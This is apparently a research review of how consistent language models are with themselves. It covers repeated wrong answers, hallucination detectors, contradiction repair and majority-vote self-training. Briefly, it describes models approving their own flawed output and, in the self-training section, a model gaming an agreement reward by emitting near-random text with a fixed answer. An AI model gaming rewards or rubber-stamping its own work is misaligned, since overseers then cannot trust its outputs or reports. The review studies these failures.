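*Too Consistent to Detect* calls a wrong answer a self-consistent error if the model gives it in all 16 tries. The researchers counted these errors on trivia and science questions in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, none of them reasoning models. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. Repeating a question therefore exposes a smaller share of a large model's mistakes.

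The researchers then tested how well various detectors could tell wrong answers from right ones. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B on the science questions.

| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
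|---|---|---|
| **Semantic entropy** | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| **Probability of the answer's tokens** | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| **Asking the model if its answer is true** | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| **Classifier reading the model's internal state** | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| **The same classifier plus a second model** | 0.94 | 0.87 |

The fall to 0.46 follows almost directly from the definition. The researchers selected errors that showed no disagreement, so a method that measures disagreement can't detect them. The results in the next three rows are more informative, because those methods don't compare answers but still did worse on self-consistent errors. Even inside the model, a stable mistake looks more like knowledge than an unstable one. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) makes a similar point about what it calls "stubborn hallucinations".

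The researchers used fairly low randomness, and some of these errors might have varied at a higher setting.

One model can also be more consistent than another without being more accurate. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers that 53 people on a graduate course had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, which are not reasoning models. In a direct comparison on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, the full GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and its most common answer was wrong in 48% of those. GPT-4.1 mini did so in 62% of cases, and its most common answer was wrong in 36% of those.

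Overall, the smaller model was slightly more accurate, 52% to 48%. The course participants wrote their own prompts and didn't record the exact model versions, so Ding repeated the comparison on 48 questions with fixed versions and one prompt. This time the two models were equally accurate, and the full GPT-4.1 again gave more consistent answers. Some of the consistency on GPQA also came from the position of the options rather than their content.

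### Asking a second model

Different models often make different stable errors. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a stable error. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) also found that whether a question produces a stable error depends on the model.

The method in the last row of the table uses this difference. The researchers gave Llama's answers to Qwen2.5-14B and trained a second classifier on Qwen's internal state as it read them. Combining the two classifiers raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.79 to 0.87. In another test, even 3-billion-parameter models helped check answers from Qwen2.5-7B, though a 70-billion-parameter Llama helped more.

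The 9.6% figure may overstate how independent the two models are, because it counts only questions where the second model made the same mistake every time, not those where it did so occasionally. In an exploratory check, Ding found that smaller GPT and Claude models chose the same wrong options on GPQA more often than their general preferences among the options would predict. Comparing models' answers can't correct a misconception that they all learned from the same web pages.

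Even when several models agree on an answer, it can be wrong. *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability* (2026) tested 34 models on 169 radiology questions, first directly and then with reasoning over retrieved documents. With retrieval and reasoning, agreement increased on the right answer for 95 questions and on a wrong answer for 11.

### Consistent models and consistent answers

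Comparing two models is different from comparing two answers from the same model. In *How Reliable are LLMs as Knowledge Bases?*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2024) tested 26 models, none of them reasoning models. For each answer a model gave, they created 20 multiple-choice questions offering that answer, three alternatives and "unsure", then counted how often the model chose its original answer.

The researchers argue that a reliable model should be consistent when it is right and inconsistent when it is wrong, because its mistakes would then be easy to spot. Individual models tended to be more consistent on their right answers. But models that were more consistent when right also tended to be more consistent when wrong, with a correlation of 0.81 when the prompt contained no worked examples. Larger models were more consistent even when wrong. Some of the wrong answers were about people the researchers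 had invented, so the models couldn't have learned anything about them.

A model can also keep getting a question wrong while giving different answers. In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) tested 16 small models, including a reasoning version of Qwen3, on 3,000 factual questions. They asked each question first on its own and then in a group of five that called for a longer answer. For nearly every model, the two answers were either both right or both wrong 73% to 78% of the time.

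That agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because a model that got 40% right in each format would get matching grades 52% of the time by chance. In every model, both answers were wrong at least slightly more often than both were right. Two wrong answers also count as a match even if they differ, such as "264 to 243 BCE" and "264 to 241 AD" when the right dates are 264 to 241 BCE. In most mismatches, the model answered correctly when asked the question alone and wrongly in the longer answer. Accuracy fell from 51% on the first question in a group to 30% on the fifth.

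### A model grading its own work

Many systems have a model check its own output, which is useful only if the check can catch mistakes. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) measured how often ten leading models agreed with themselves. In each test, a model produced something to meet a requirement, then judged in a separate prompt whether the result met it. In one test, the model rewrote a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the right answer, then had to answer it.

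The models averaged only 0.40 on that task, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They did much better on most, but not all, tasks about examples and properties. Gemini 2.5 Pro described the six-yard line on a football pitch, listed its attributes, and then rejected its own list.

Mancoridis and Hitzig then compared these scores with how often each model repeated clinical mistakes that doctors had confirmed. Models with higher agreement scores also repeated more of the mistakes, even after the researchers adjusted for medical exam scores. But within a single model, higher agreement on a medical concept didn't predict more mistakes on it. The link between agreement and mistakes comes from comparing ten models, which also differ in many other ways.

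A tendency for models to approve their own work could explain part of the link. A model that approves whatever it has written will score well on most of these tests but also miss its own mistakes. The link weakened considerably when the researchers left out the test that asked models to write an answer with incomplete reasoning and then judge it. Many of the clinical mistakes were similar, such as advice that omitted a safety warning.

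### What thinking does to agreement

The clearest evidence on reasoning models comes from *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026). Althoubi tested Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters, with thinking switched on and off. Each model answered every problem eight times, on three sets of maths problems and two multiple-choice tests. Althoubi then calculated how likely two randomly chosen wrong answers to the same problem were to match.

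For example, suppose six of the eight answers are wrong, and four of them are 12 and two are 15. Of the 6 × 5 = 30 ordered pairs of wrong answers, 4 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 14 match, so the score is 14/30, or about 0.47. The table shows the average scores on three of the tests.

| | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| **MATH-500, 8B** | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| **MATH-500, 32B** | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| **GPQA Diamond, 8B** | 0.65 | 0.77 |
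| **GPQA Diamond, 32B** | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| **MMLU-Pro, 8B** | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| **MMLU-Pro, 32B** | 0.59 | 0.77 |

In all ten model-test pairs, a model's wrong answers to the same problem matched each other more often with thinking on. This could be because a thinking model fails mainly on hard problems, which might lead to more uniform mistakes. To check, Althoubi repeated the analysis using only problems that each model got wrong at least twice in each mode. Nine pairs had enough of these problems, and all nine gave the same result.

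More uniform mistakes should make voting less useful. But thinking also reduced the average share of problems on which fewer than half of the eight answers were right, from 36.9% to 13.6%. The two effects roughly cancelled out. On MATH-500, voting achieved about a quarter of the remaining possible improvement for both reasoning and ordinary models.

Agreement also remained a good guide to which answers were right. For the 8-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, agreement predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.92 with thinking and 0.95 without. On the other four tests together, the AUROC was 0.81 with thinking and 0.87 without. Nobody has run the same comparison on closed-book questions with short free-form answers, where a model can't check its work. On those questions, thinking might lead a model to repeat the same false answer, or it might help the model recall the right fact more reliably,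 as it did for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 on WikiProfile.

### Reasoning can hide other signs of error

Written reasoning also affects the other clues that an answer is wrong. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025) told four models (a small distilled R1 and three ordinary models) to reason step by step before answering, and tested eight ways of detecting errors. Detection got worse in 440 of 768 combinations of model, test, prompt, grading method and detector.

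That is 57%, so reasoning often helped detection too. The comparison is also hard to interpret because reasoning usually raised accuracy. If reasoning fixes the easy mistakes, the detector is left with only the hard ones.

Reasoning can mislead a detector. For example, a model asked for Walter Matthau's first film cited "reliable sources such as IMDb and Wikipedia" and gave a wrong answer. Its stated certainty rose from 0.2 without reasoning to 1.0 with it. Sampling still showed some uncertainty, since the right answer, *The Kentuckian*, appeared in 3 of 15 samples in one test and 1 of 20 in another.

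Cheng and colleagues' counts only partly support their conclusion that methods based on consistency hold up best. The researchers tried each method in 96 combinations. Two consistency-based methods got worse in 48 and 56 of them, and a method that had the model judge its own answer against other samples got worse in 68. But a method based on the model's attention, a part of its internal state, got worse in only 41.

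### Comparing the traces as well as the answers

If a model reaches the same answer through contradictory lines of reasoning, it probably doesn't know the answer. Wang, Su and colleagues (2026) built a detector called RACE on this idea in *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection*. In their example, they asked a small distilled R1 for the headquarters of the multinational company that Robert Smith founded. Three of four responses said New York. One trace reached that answer through Ogilvy, another through Smith Barney, and a third mentioned Procter & Gamble before settling on "Smith & Nance". The answer was wrong, but a check of the final answers alone would have found little disagreement.

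RACE first uses a small model to condense each trace to the steps that lead to its answer. It then adds up four scores:

- how much the other traces contradict the steps in the main one
- how much the final answers vary in meaning
- how poorly the main trace predicts the other sampled answers
- what share of the names in the full trace disappear from the condensed version, as a sign of speculation

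The table compares its AUROC with those of two methods that use only the answers. SINdex refines semantic entropy by giving less weight to groups whose answers match loosely. The researchers couldn't calculate semantic entropy for R1 because their version needs token probabilities, which R1's API didn't provide.

| | Semantic entropy | SINdex | RACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek-R1, HotpotQA** | – | 0.75 | 0.77 |
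| **DeepSeek-R1, TriviaQA** | – | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| **QwQ-32B, HotpotQA** | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| **QwQ-32B, TriviaQA** | 0.65 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| **Distilled R1 14B, HotpotQA** | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| **Distilled R1 14B, TriviaQA** | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.87 |

RACE beat every other method in 27 of 28 combinations of reasoning model and test. On HotpotQA, semantic entropy performed close to chance, but SINdex, which uses only the answers, did far better, so agreement between answers was still informative. Semantic entropy may have done poorly because of how it handles long responses or because it uses token probabilities.

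Most of RACE's success therefore comes from comparing answers, and comparing traces adds a few points. RACE takes about 49% longer than producing a single answer, compared with 41% for SINdex. It could still miss an error if the model repeats the same wrong answer and reasoning every time, and Wang and colleagues don't report results for self-consistent errors separately.

### When agreement is useful evidence

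The value of agreement depends on how often the model repeats the same wrong answer. Suppose a model gets 700 of 1,000 questions right and gives the same answer every time on 560 of those. If it also repeats the same wrong answer every time on 60 of the other 300, then 560 of its 620 unanimous answers are right, or 90%. If it does so on 180 of them, the figure drops to 76%. Its accuracy is the same in both cases, and its user can't tell which case applies without checking some of the answers.

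The best evidence for trusting agreement on closed-book questions comes from SimpleQA. Wei and colleagues asked several models the same questions 100 times each. For every model, the more often it gave its most common answer, the more likely that answer was to be right. Answers that o1-preview, an early reasoning model, gave 70% of the time were right about 70% of the time, and its other answers followed a similar pattern. The other models were less well calibrated. These results are averages, and SimpleQA's questions date from 2024, but they show that agreement in a reasoning model can be evidence that its answer is right.

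Recent results for voting are less clear. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (Mehta, 2026) tested four models on 100 grade-school maths problems. Taking the most common of five answers raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 78% to 90%, but lowered Claude Opus 4.5's from 78% to 74.3%. Both starting scores are surprisingly low for problems this easy, and DeepSeek-V3.2 got 98%. Mehta limited responses to 1,024 tokens, and the program took the last number in the text if it found no clearly marked answer, so some of the apparent mistakes may be answers that were cut off or misread.

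Agreement seems more useful for deciding whether to answer than for choosing the answer. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) compared the two uses in AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. Voting over three runs raised accuracy by at most two points, because an early wrong step often led to the same wrong result. Accepting an answer only when all three runs agreed raised accuracy by 6 to 14 points for three of the four models, but left 38% to 46% of the tasks without an answer.

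## Can removing contradictions make a model more accurate?

Removing contradictions can make a model more accurate, but only if the process tends to keep true answers and change false ones. Every contradiction contains at least one mistake, but resolving it requires a way to select which answer to change, usually by keeping the answers the model is more confident in.

### Three statements about a sparrow

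*Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (Mitchell, Noh and colleagues, 2022) describes a model called Macaw that answered yes when asked whether a sparrow is a bird and whether birds have feet, but no when asked whether a sparrow has feet. Suppose reversing an answer carries a penalty equal to the model's confidence in it. The table gives two invented sets of confidences.

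| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| **A sparrow is a bird** | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **Birds have feet** | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| **A sparrow has no feet** | 0.60 | 0.97 |

Reversing any one of the three answers removes the contradiction. In case A, the repair with the lowest penalty, 0.60, is to say that the sparrow has feet, which makes all three answers right. In case B, the repair with the lowest penalty, 0.90, is to deny that birds have feet. This makes the answers consistent, but only one is right instead of two, because the answer about birds in general is now wrong as well as the one about sparrows.

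A random repair would reduce the number of right answers on average. It would leave three right answers a third of the time and one otherwise, an average of about 1.7, compared with 2 before the repair. A repair has to change the wrong answer at least half the time to avoid lowering the average here.

Asking about more birds would help in case B. If the model also said that eagles and robins have feet, denying that birds have feet would conflict with those answers too, so the right repair would have the lowest total penalty. This works only if the model doesn't make the same mistake about eagles and robins.

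### Scattered errors and shared errors

Consistency therefore carries information about truth when a model's errors are scattered, and much less when they share a cause. Suppose a model answers two versions of a question, each independently right with probability p, and its wrong answers are spread evenly over m possibilities. If the two answers agree, the probability that they are right is

p² / (p² + (1 − p)² / m)

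When answers from a model that is right 40% of the time agree, the probability that they are right is 98% with 100 possible wrong answers and 82% with ten. With only one possible wrong answer it is 31%, so agreement makes the answer less likely to be right. If the model has a fixed belief about each question, its answers always agree and the probability stays at 40%.

Similarly, repairing contradictions between answers to different questions can correct a false answer only if it contradicts true ones. If a model has a chronology exactly backwards, its answers about the order of events are consistent with each other, so there is no contradiction to repair.

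### BeliefBank and ConCoRD

The best-known early systems left the model unchanged and corrected its answers afterwards. In *BeliefBank*, Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021) asked the language model Macaw whether thousands of simple statements about 85 animals and plants were true. They also supplied 2,612 rules, such as that a dog has a tail and that nothing is both a bird and a fish. Reversing an answer carried a penalty based on the model's confidence, and breaking a rule also carried a penalty. A weighted MaxSAT solver then looked for the set of answers with the lowest total penalty.

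The researchers also tried adding the model's earlier answers to the prompt. For example, Macaw said that a swallow has gills, but reversed that answer when the prompt included its own statement that a swallow is not a fish.

The table shows the results after all the questions. Accuracy is an F1 score, which combines the share of accepted statements that are true with the share of true statements that the model accepts. Consistency is the share of applicable rules that the answers obey.

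| | Accuracy (F1) | Consistency (%) |
|---|---|---|
| **Macaw alone** | 69.3 | 72.5 |
| **Random reminders on the same subject** | 77.8 | 72.3 |
| **Solver** | 85.8 | 96.0 |
| **Solver and relevant reminders** | 86.6 | 97.0 |

The solver greatly improved both accuracy and consistency. But random reminders raised accuracy by 8.5 points without making the answers any more consistent, so the system could also become more accurate in ways other than removing contradictions.

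Macaw's errors suited this kind of repair. It accepted about 98% of the true statements, but only about 54% of the statements it accepted were true. The false statements it accepted included some very odd ones, such as that a poodle is a bathroom, which tend to clash with many correct answers. When it accepted that a pine is both a plant and a vertebrate, the solver dropped "vertebrate", because rejecting "plant" would have conflicted with a pine being a tree.

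The same procedure changed Macaw's correct answer that a rat is not a cat to the incorrect answer that it is. Macaw's other outputs included that rats catch mice and have tails. Several weak rules connected such features with cats, and together they outweighed the stronger evidence that a rat is not a cat.

Two features of the test make the accuracy gain look larger than it would elsewhere. People had filtered the rules for accuracy, so the system received knowledge about the world that didn't come from Macaw. The researchers also labelled only some of the statements by hand and used the same rules to work out the other labels. Making the answers obey the rules would therefore tend to bring them closer to those labels.

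Mitchell and colleagues built a system, ConCoRD, that repairs contradictions without handwritten rules. A second language model judges whether one answer implies or contradicts another, and a solver then weighs those judgments against the first model's confidence in its answers. In one example, the first model's top answer is Tbilisi for the capitals of both Georgia and Afghanistan. The two answers conflict, and the repair with the smallest penalty is to change the answer for Afghanistan to Kabul, the model's second choice.

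On nearly the same animal and plant statements, ConCoRD raised the F1 score of one version of Macaw from 83.1 to 91.4 and its consistency from 83.5% to 92.0%. The starting scores differ from those in *BeliefBank*, so the gains aren't directly comparable. When the researchers used the handwritten rules instead, the answers were more consistent, at 93.4%, but less accurate, with an F1 score of only 86.2.

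ConCoRD also helped models answer questions about pictures by choosing between each model's two most likely answers. It raised the accuracy of one model, LXMERT, from 65.6% to 70.6%. Always choosing the right answer when it was one of the two would have raised accuracy to 82.4%, so checking for contradictions achieved less than a third of the possible gain.

### Splitting the difference between forecasts

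Fixing a contradiction between yes-or-no answers means reversing at least one of them, but contradictory probabilities can each be adjusted part of the way. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a forecaster who gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. Any win by at least 5% is also a win by at least 1%, so the second probability can't be higher than the first. The smallest change that fixes this is to set both to 45%.

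If the true probabilities are 50% and 40%, both forecasts have improved. If they are 40% and 30%, one forecast has gone from exactly right to five points off, and the other has improved from 20 points off to 15.

If a set of probabilities is inconsistent, moving it to the nearest consistent set reduces the total squared error however events turn out. An earlier theorem guarantees this, and *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) extends that theorem.

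The guaranteed improvement can leave the model's yes-or-no answers unchanged, as the sparrow example shows. Suppose the model gives probabilities of 1 to "a sparrow is a bird", 1 to "birds have feet" and 0 to "a sparrow has feet". The nearest consistent probabilities are 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3. If all three statements are true, the total squared error falls from 1 to 2/3 because the probabilities are less extreme, even though the model hasn't identified the wrong answer. Rounding the new probabilities to yes or no still gives yes, yes and no, which is the original contradiction.

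### Reading the reasoning behind the forecasts

Yuan and colleagues wanted to use evidence about which forecast was better. They had GPT-5.1 forecast real events using a search engine and explain each forecast. For every question, another model wrote related questions about the opposite outcome, a full set of alternatives where possible, and a chain of broader and narrower events. GPT-5.1 also forecast each of these separately. The researchers then trained a smaller model to read the whole group of forecasts, including the reasoning, and produce revised probabilities.

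They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not), so lower is better. On 1,587 test questions, the score fell 9.3%, from 0.152 to 0.138. The measures of contradiction fell by 82% to 90%.

The table compares the full method with alternatives. The second column shows the change in one kind of contradiction, probabilities that should add up to 1 but don't. Negative numbers are better in both columns.

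| | Brier score (%) | Contradictions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| **Full method** | −9.3 | −86 |
| **No reward for consistency in training** | −9.7 | −52 |
| **Ten forecasts of one question, no related questions** | −8.9 | −58 |
| **No access to the reasoning** | −2.7 | −82 |
| **Nearest consistent probabilities** | −2.8 | −100 |
| **GPT-5.1 told to make the forecasts consistent** | +4.0 | −100 |

The reasoning clearly matters, since removing it eliminated most of the gain in accuracy. But neither the consistency objective nor the related questions measurably improved accuracy. The model gained about as much when it instead read ten separate explanations of the same forecast. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from using real outcomes to learn how to judge a forecaster's reasoning. Removing contradictions was a separate result, and it didn't reduce accuracy.

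That is still useful, because people who act on several forecasts need them to be consistent. In the last row, GPT-5.1 removed every contradiction when asked, but its forecasts got worse. It received the initial probabilities but not the reasoning behind them.

### Penalties for incoherence

Another approach is to train the model to contradict itself less. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes a penalty equal to the guaranteed profit a bettor could make from the model's inconsistent beliefs, known as a Dutch book. This penalty can be calculated without knowing the correct answers. The paper reports no training experiments, and Andrews stresses that coherent beliefs can still be terrible.

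Dragonevskiy gives a reason why ordinary training leaves contradictions in a model. Suppose two equally prolific writers have different styles, and one accepts a claim that the other rejects. Each uses their own style 80% of the time and the other's style the rest of the time. A model that imitates their writing perfectly will give the claim a probability of 80% in one style and 20% in the other. A larger model or more text from the same writers won't change this. Forcing the two probabilities to match could produce 50% in both styles, which is consistent but doesn't show which writer is right.

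In the experiments, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to answer factual questions, either with or without a penalty for inconsistency. The penalty applied when the probabilities of a statement and its negation didn't add up to 1, or when the same statement got different probabilities in Russian and English question formats. The table shows averages on new questions. The negation error is half the distance between 1 and the sum of the two probabilities. Chain questions require combining several comparisons.

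| | Negation error | Facts right (%) | Chain questions right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No penalty, first experiment** | 0.331 | 86.2 | 95.0 |
| **Penalty** | 0.003 | 78.9 | 70.4 |
| **No penalty, second experiment** | 0.282 | 83.2 | 94.0 |
| **Penalty and truth anchor** | 0.0015 | 84.8 | 91.4 |

In the first experiment, the penalty nearly eliminated contradictions between statements and their negations, but accuracy on the chain questions fell to chance in two of the four runs. Dragonevskiy found that runs failed in two ways. The model either gave every statement a probability of 50%, which is coherent but uninformative, or settled on extreme probabilities that were coherent but had little to do with the truth.

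The second experiment added a "truth anchor", a further penalty for the distance between the model's probabilities and the known truth of some statements. Accuracy recovered, but the 1.6-point lead on facts was well within the variation between runs. The anchor also gave the model information about what was true, so even a real lead wouldn't show that coherence had made the model more accurate.

Dragonevskiy also adjusted the untrained model's probabilities to the nearest consistent ones. This raised accuracy from 52.7% to 61.2% on pairs of a statement and its negation, but lowered it from 50.0% to 46.8% on pairs of two wordings of the same statement. The model had been doing no better than chance on the reworded pairs, so making its answers agree did not make them more accurate.

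Making a model more accurate can also make it more consistent. Andrews cites work in which training models on the outcomes of forecasts reduced their contradictions, even though the training didn't reward consistency. Yuan and colleagues' version without a consistency reward also removed about half the contradictions in the table.

### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

Reinforcement learning normally needs an answer key, but in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used majority voting instead. Their model wrote 32 solutions to each maths problem, and they rewarded every solution that reached the most common answer, whether or not that answer was right.

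For example, a model might give the right answer 60% of the time on 50 problems. On another 50, it might give the right answer 20% of the time and one particular wrong answer 50% of the time. Its overall accuracy is 40%. The reward strengthens the most common answer to each problem, so the model ends up always right on the first 50 and always wrong on the others. Accuracy rises to 50% and the answers become perfectly consistent, but the model no longer gives the right answers it sometimes gave on the harder problems. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) includes a formal version of this argument, in which training drives the probability of the model's most likely answer to 1 even if that answer is wrong.

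Shafayat and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model specialized in maths separately on each of three sets of problems. The early gains were large, at best roughly doubling the model's average accuracy on three other sets of competition problems. With two of the training sets, the method did about as well as training on the true answers.

On the third and hardest set, DAPO, accuracy peaked after roughly 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed, while training on the true answers kept improving the model past that point. As accuracy collapsed, the reward for agreement suddenly rose. The model had begun to write almost random text followed by the same final answer, nearly regardless of the problem. A model that always gives the same answer earns the maximum reward for agreement, even if it solves none of the problems.

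Other experiments found similar problems. In *From the Inside Out* (2026), agreement rose much faster when rewards were based on majority votes than when they were based on true answers, without a matching rise in accuracy. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found that only maths-specialized models improved in its main comparison. A general 3-billion-parameter Qwen model improved on science questions at first, but collapsed after 500 steps as it converged on a single output.

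Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to prevent or delay the collapse. The first is to stop training when accuracy falls on a small set of problems with known answers; 1% of DAPO, about 170 problems, was enough. The second is to train only on the easiest third of the problems, which the researchers could identify by how often the model's answers agreed. The third is to take the majority answers from the original model and keep them fixed. This did about as well and kept training stable, because the model could no longer change the answer key by changing its own answers. *Co-rewarding* (2025), which uses rephrased versions of each question, also avoided the sharp decline that occurred with ordinary majority voting.

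Rahman and colleagues tested faulty answer keys by replacing some of the correct answers with the model's own most common wrong answer. Qwen models still improved on maths and science when as many as 70% of the answers in the key were wrong. This also suggests that a faulty but fixed key can be safer than one that changes with the model's answers, at least if some of the fixed answers are right.

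Whether this works also depends on the model's earlier training. In the same study, an ordinary 3-billion-parameter Llama model gained nothing from majority-vote rewards. A version first trained on reasoning traces improved, and it improved more if it had also been trained on a large amount of maths text. Fine-tuning on the final solutions alone didn't help.

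## How should an evaluation measure consistency and knowledge separately?

An evaluation should test each fact several times and in several ways, then report right answers, wrong answers, abstentions and each kind of consistency separately. Most benchmarks use each question once and report a single accuracy score. That score can't distinguish a model that gets the same 60% of questions right every time from one that gets a different 60% right on each attempt. It also can't distinguish a model that lacks a fact from one that has it but reasons badly about it.

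### What an accuracy score hides

In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) gave 16 models several versions of each question from eight multiple-choice benchmarks, changing only things that shouldn't affect the answer. For Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, they used 20 orderings of the answer options. For TruthfulQA, they used 50 orderings of the six worked examples at the start of the prompt.

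The largest model from each of six families got 28% to 35% of the Med-HALT questions right, and reordering the options hardly changed these scores. The standard deviation was under half a percentage point for every model except Bloom-7.1B. But all the models except Llama-3-8B-Instruct changed their answer at least once on half or more of the questions. Accuracy stayed level because each new order corrected about as many answers as it made wrong.

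These percentages make the models look very unstable, partly because one different answer in 20 is enough to count. Ganesh and colleagues therefore also give each question an agreement score, which is the chance that two randomly chosen versions get the same answer. If a model picks amoxicillin for 18 of the 20 orders and another drug for the other two, the agreement is 0.81. With a split of 17 and 3, it is 0.73.

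The researchers call a question stable if its agreement is at least 0.8, and sort the questions into three groups: stable and right, stable and wrong, and unstable. A question with lower agreement counts as unstable even if the model answers the standard version correctly, because the model might get the next version wrong.

One Med-HALT question describes a pregnant woman with fever and joint pain who is being tested for Lyme disease. Llama-3-8B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct make the same error on the standard version, so an ordinary benchmark gives them the same score. When the options are reordered, Llama-3-8B changes its answer, but the Instruct version always picks tetracycline, which, unlike amoxicillin, has known risks in pregnancy. Asking again with the options reordered would therefore expose only Llama-3-8B's error.

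Models had similar accuracy on Med-HALT and TruthfulQA, but their errors were mostly unstable on Med-HALT and mostly stable on TruthfulQA. That makes sense, because TruthfulQA targets popular misconceptions. For example, Llama-3-8B-Instruct consistently named Rosa Parks as the first person in the US civil rights movement to refuse to give up a bus seat to a white passenger, but Claudette Colvin had done so nine months earlier.

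Some stable errors may be due to a faulty answer key. The same model lost a point for listing Enrico Fermi, who was born in Italy but became a US citizen, among people from America with a Nobel Prize in physics. It's worth checking the key when a model gives the same "wrong" answer every time.

The high rates of instability probably don't apply to current models. The models in this study date from 2021 to 2024, none is a reasoning model, and on Med-HALT they did only somewhat better than guessing. The researchers read each model's choice from the probabilities it gave the options, so the models never had to write an answer. The sorting method doesn't depend on these conditions, but using it on free-form answers requires a way to judge whether two answers mean the same thing.

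### Detectors that respond to stability

Ganesh and colleagues used the same groups to examine four methods for detecting errors, such as asking the model whether its chosen statement is correct. They averaged each detector's scores separately over a model's right and wrong answers, then tested whether the two averages differed significantly across the 16 models. They repeated the test for stable and unstable answers. Four detectors and three benchmarks gave 12 comparisons of each kind. Average scores differed significantly between stable and unstable answers in 11 of the 12 comparisons, but between right and wrong answers in only 6 of the 12.

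These methods separated right answers from wrong ones in half the comparisons, so the researchers' conclusion that they detect consistency rather than correctness is too strong. However, a significant difference between averages doesn't show how well a detector would sort individual answers, and on TruthfulQA, where most errors are stable, no detector separated right answers from wrong ones. An evaluation that tests a detector only on unstable errors will therefore overstate how well it works.

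### Answering fast, then slowly

In *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, Yang, Gao and Wu (2025) tried to score knowledge and reasoning separately. They gave 15 models the questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Each model first answered immediately, then reasoned about its answer and could change it. They treat the accuracy of the immediate answers as a measure of knowledge, and the change in accuracy after thinking as a measure of reasoning.

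The table shows four of the models. All figures are percentages of the questions.

| | Fast answers right | Slow answers right | Wrong, then right | Right, then wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen 1.5B** | 53.9 | 50.0 | 13.8 | 17.7 |
| **Qwen 7B** | 67.8 | 71.8 | 11.8 | 7.7 |
| **Llama 70B** | 81.1 | 82.4 | 7.2 | 5.9 |
| **QwQ-32B** (reasoning) | 77.7 | 85.6 | 12.2 | 4.3 |

(The last two figures for QwQ-32B follow from the correction rates in the paper, which prints 10.0 for both.)

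The gain from thinking depended heavily on the subject. Thinking raised accuracy by an average of 19.0 points in mathematics and 11.5 in physics, but only 0.5 in biology and medicine. It lowered accuracy by 0.9 points in law and 3.0 in political science. Yang and colleagues attribute mistakes in subjects like politics to missing knowledge, which reasoning can't replace.

The pattern is believable, but the subtraction doesn't separate knowledge from reasoning, because thinking also helps models recall facts, as it did on WikiProfile. Yang and colleagues' method would count that recall as reasoning. QwQ-32B gained 10.5 points in law, and the method can't show whether the gain came from better reasoning about the cases or better recall of the law.

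The last two columns have a different problem. A model that guessed at random among four options for both its fast and slow answers would turn 25% of its wrong answers right and 75% of its right answers wrong. The smallest Llama model, with 1 billion parameters, turned 29.4% of its wrong answers right and 52.6% of its right answers wrong, not very far from those rates. Some of what looks like correction and overthinking may therefore be instability. Asking for the fast answer twice, with the options in a different order, would show how many answers change without any thinking.

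A cleaner way to test reasoning is to supply the facts. A model that can't name the Pink Floyd album from the year Picasso died may not know one of the dates, or may fail to combine them. If it still fails when the prompt gives the year Picasso died and the years of the band's albums, the problem is reasoning. If it succeeds only with those dates in the prompt, it either lacks the facts or can't recall them. The prompt should supply only the facts needed to work out the answer, not the answer itself, or the test measures copying.

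### Asking what a model doesn't know

Researchers have also tried to identify, without an answer key, which questions a model can't answer. *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?* (Zhao, Köksal and colleagues, 2025) compared six such methods. One adds "none of the above" as an option and treats that choice as a sign that the model doesn't know the answer. The others use the model's stated confidence, the probability of its answer, a classifier that reads its internal state, or a follow-up question about whether the answer is right or whether the model needs more information.

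The methods often disagreed about the same model and the same questions. For Mistral-7B, "none of the above" and stated confidence agreed on 54% of MMLU questions, close to the 50% expected from two coin flips, and on only 7% of questions from HellaSwag, a test of common sense about everyday situations. Agreement can fall this low because the methods flag very different numbers of questions, so one can classify nearly all of them as known while the other classifies nearly all of them as unknown.

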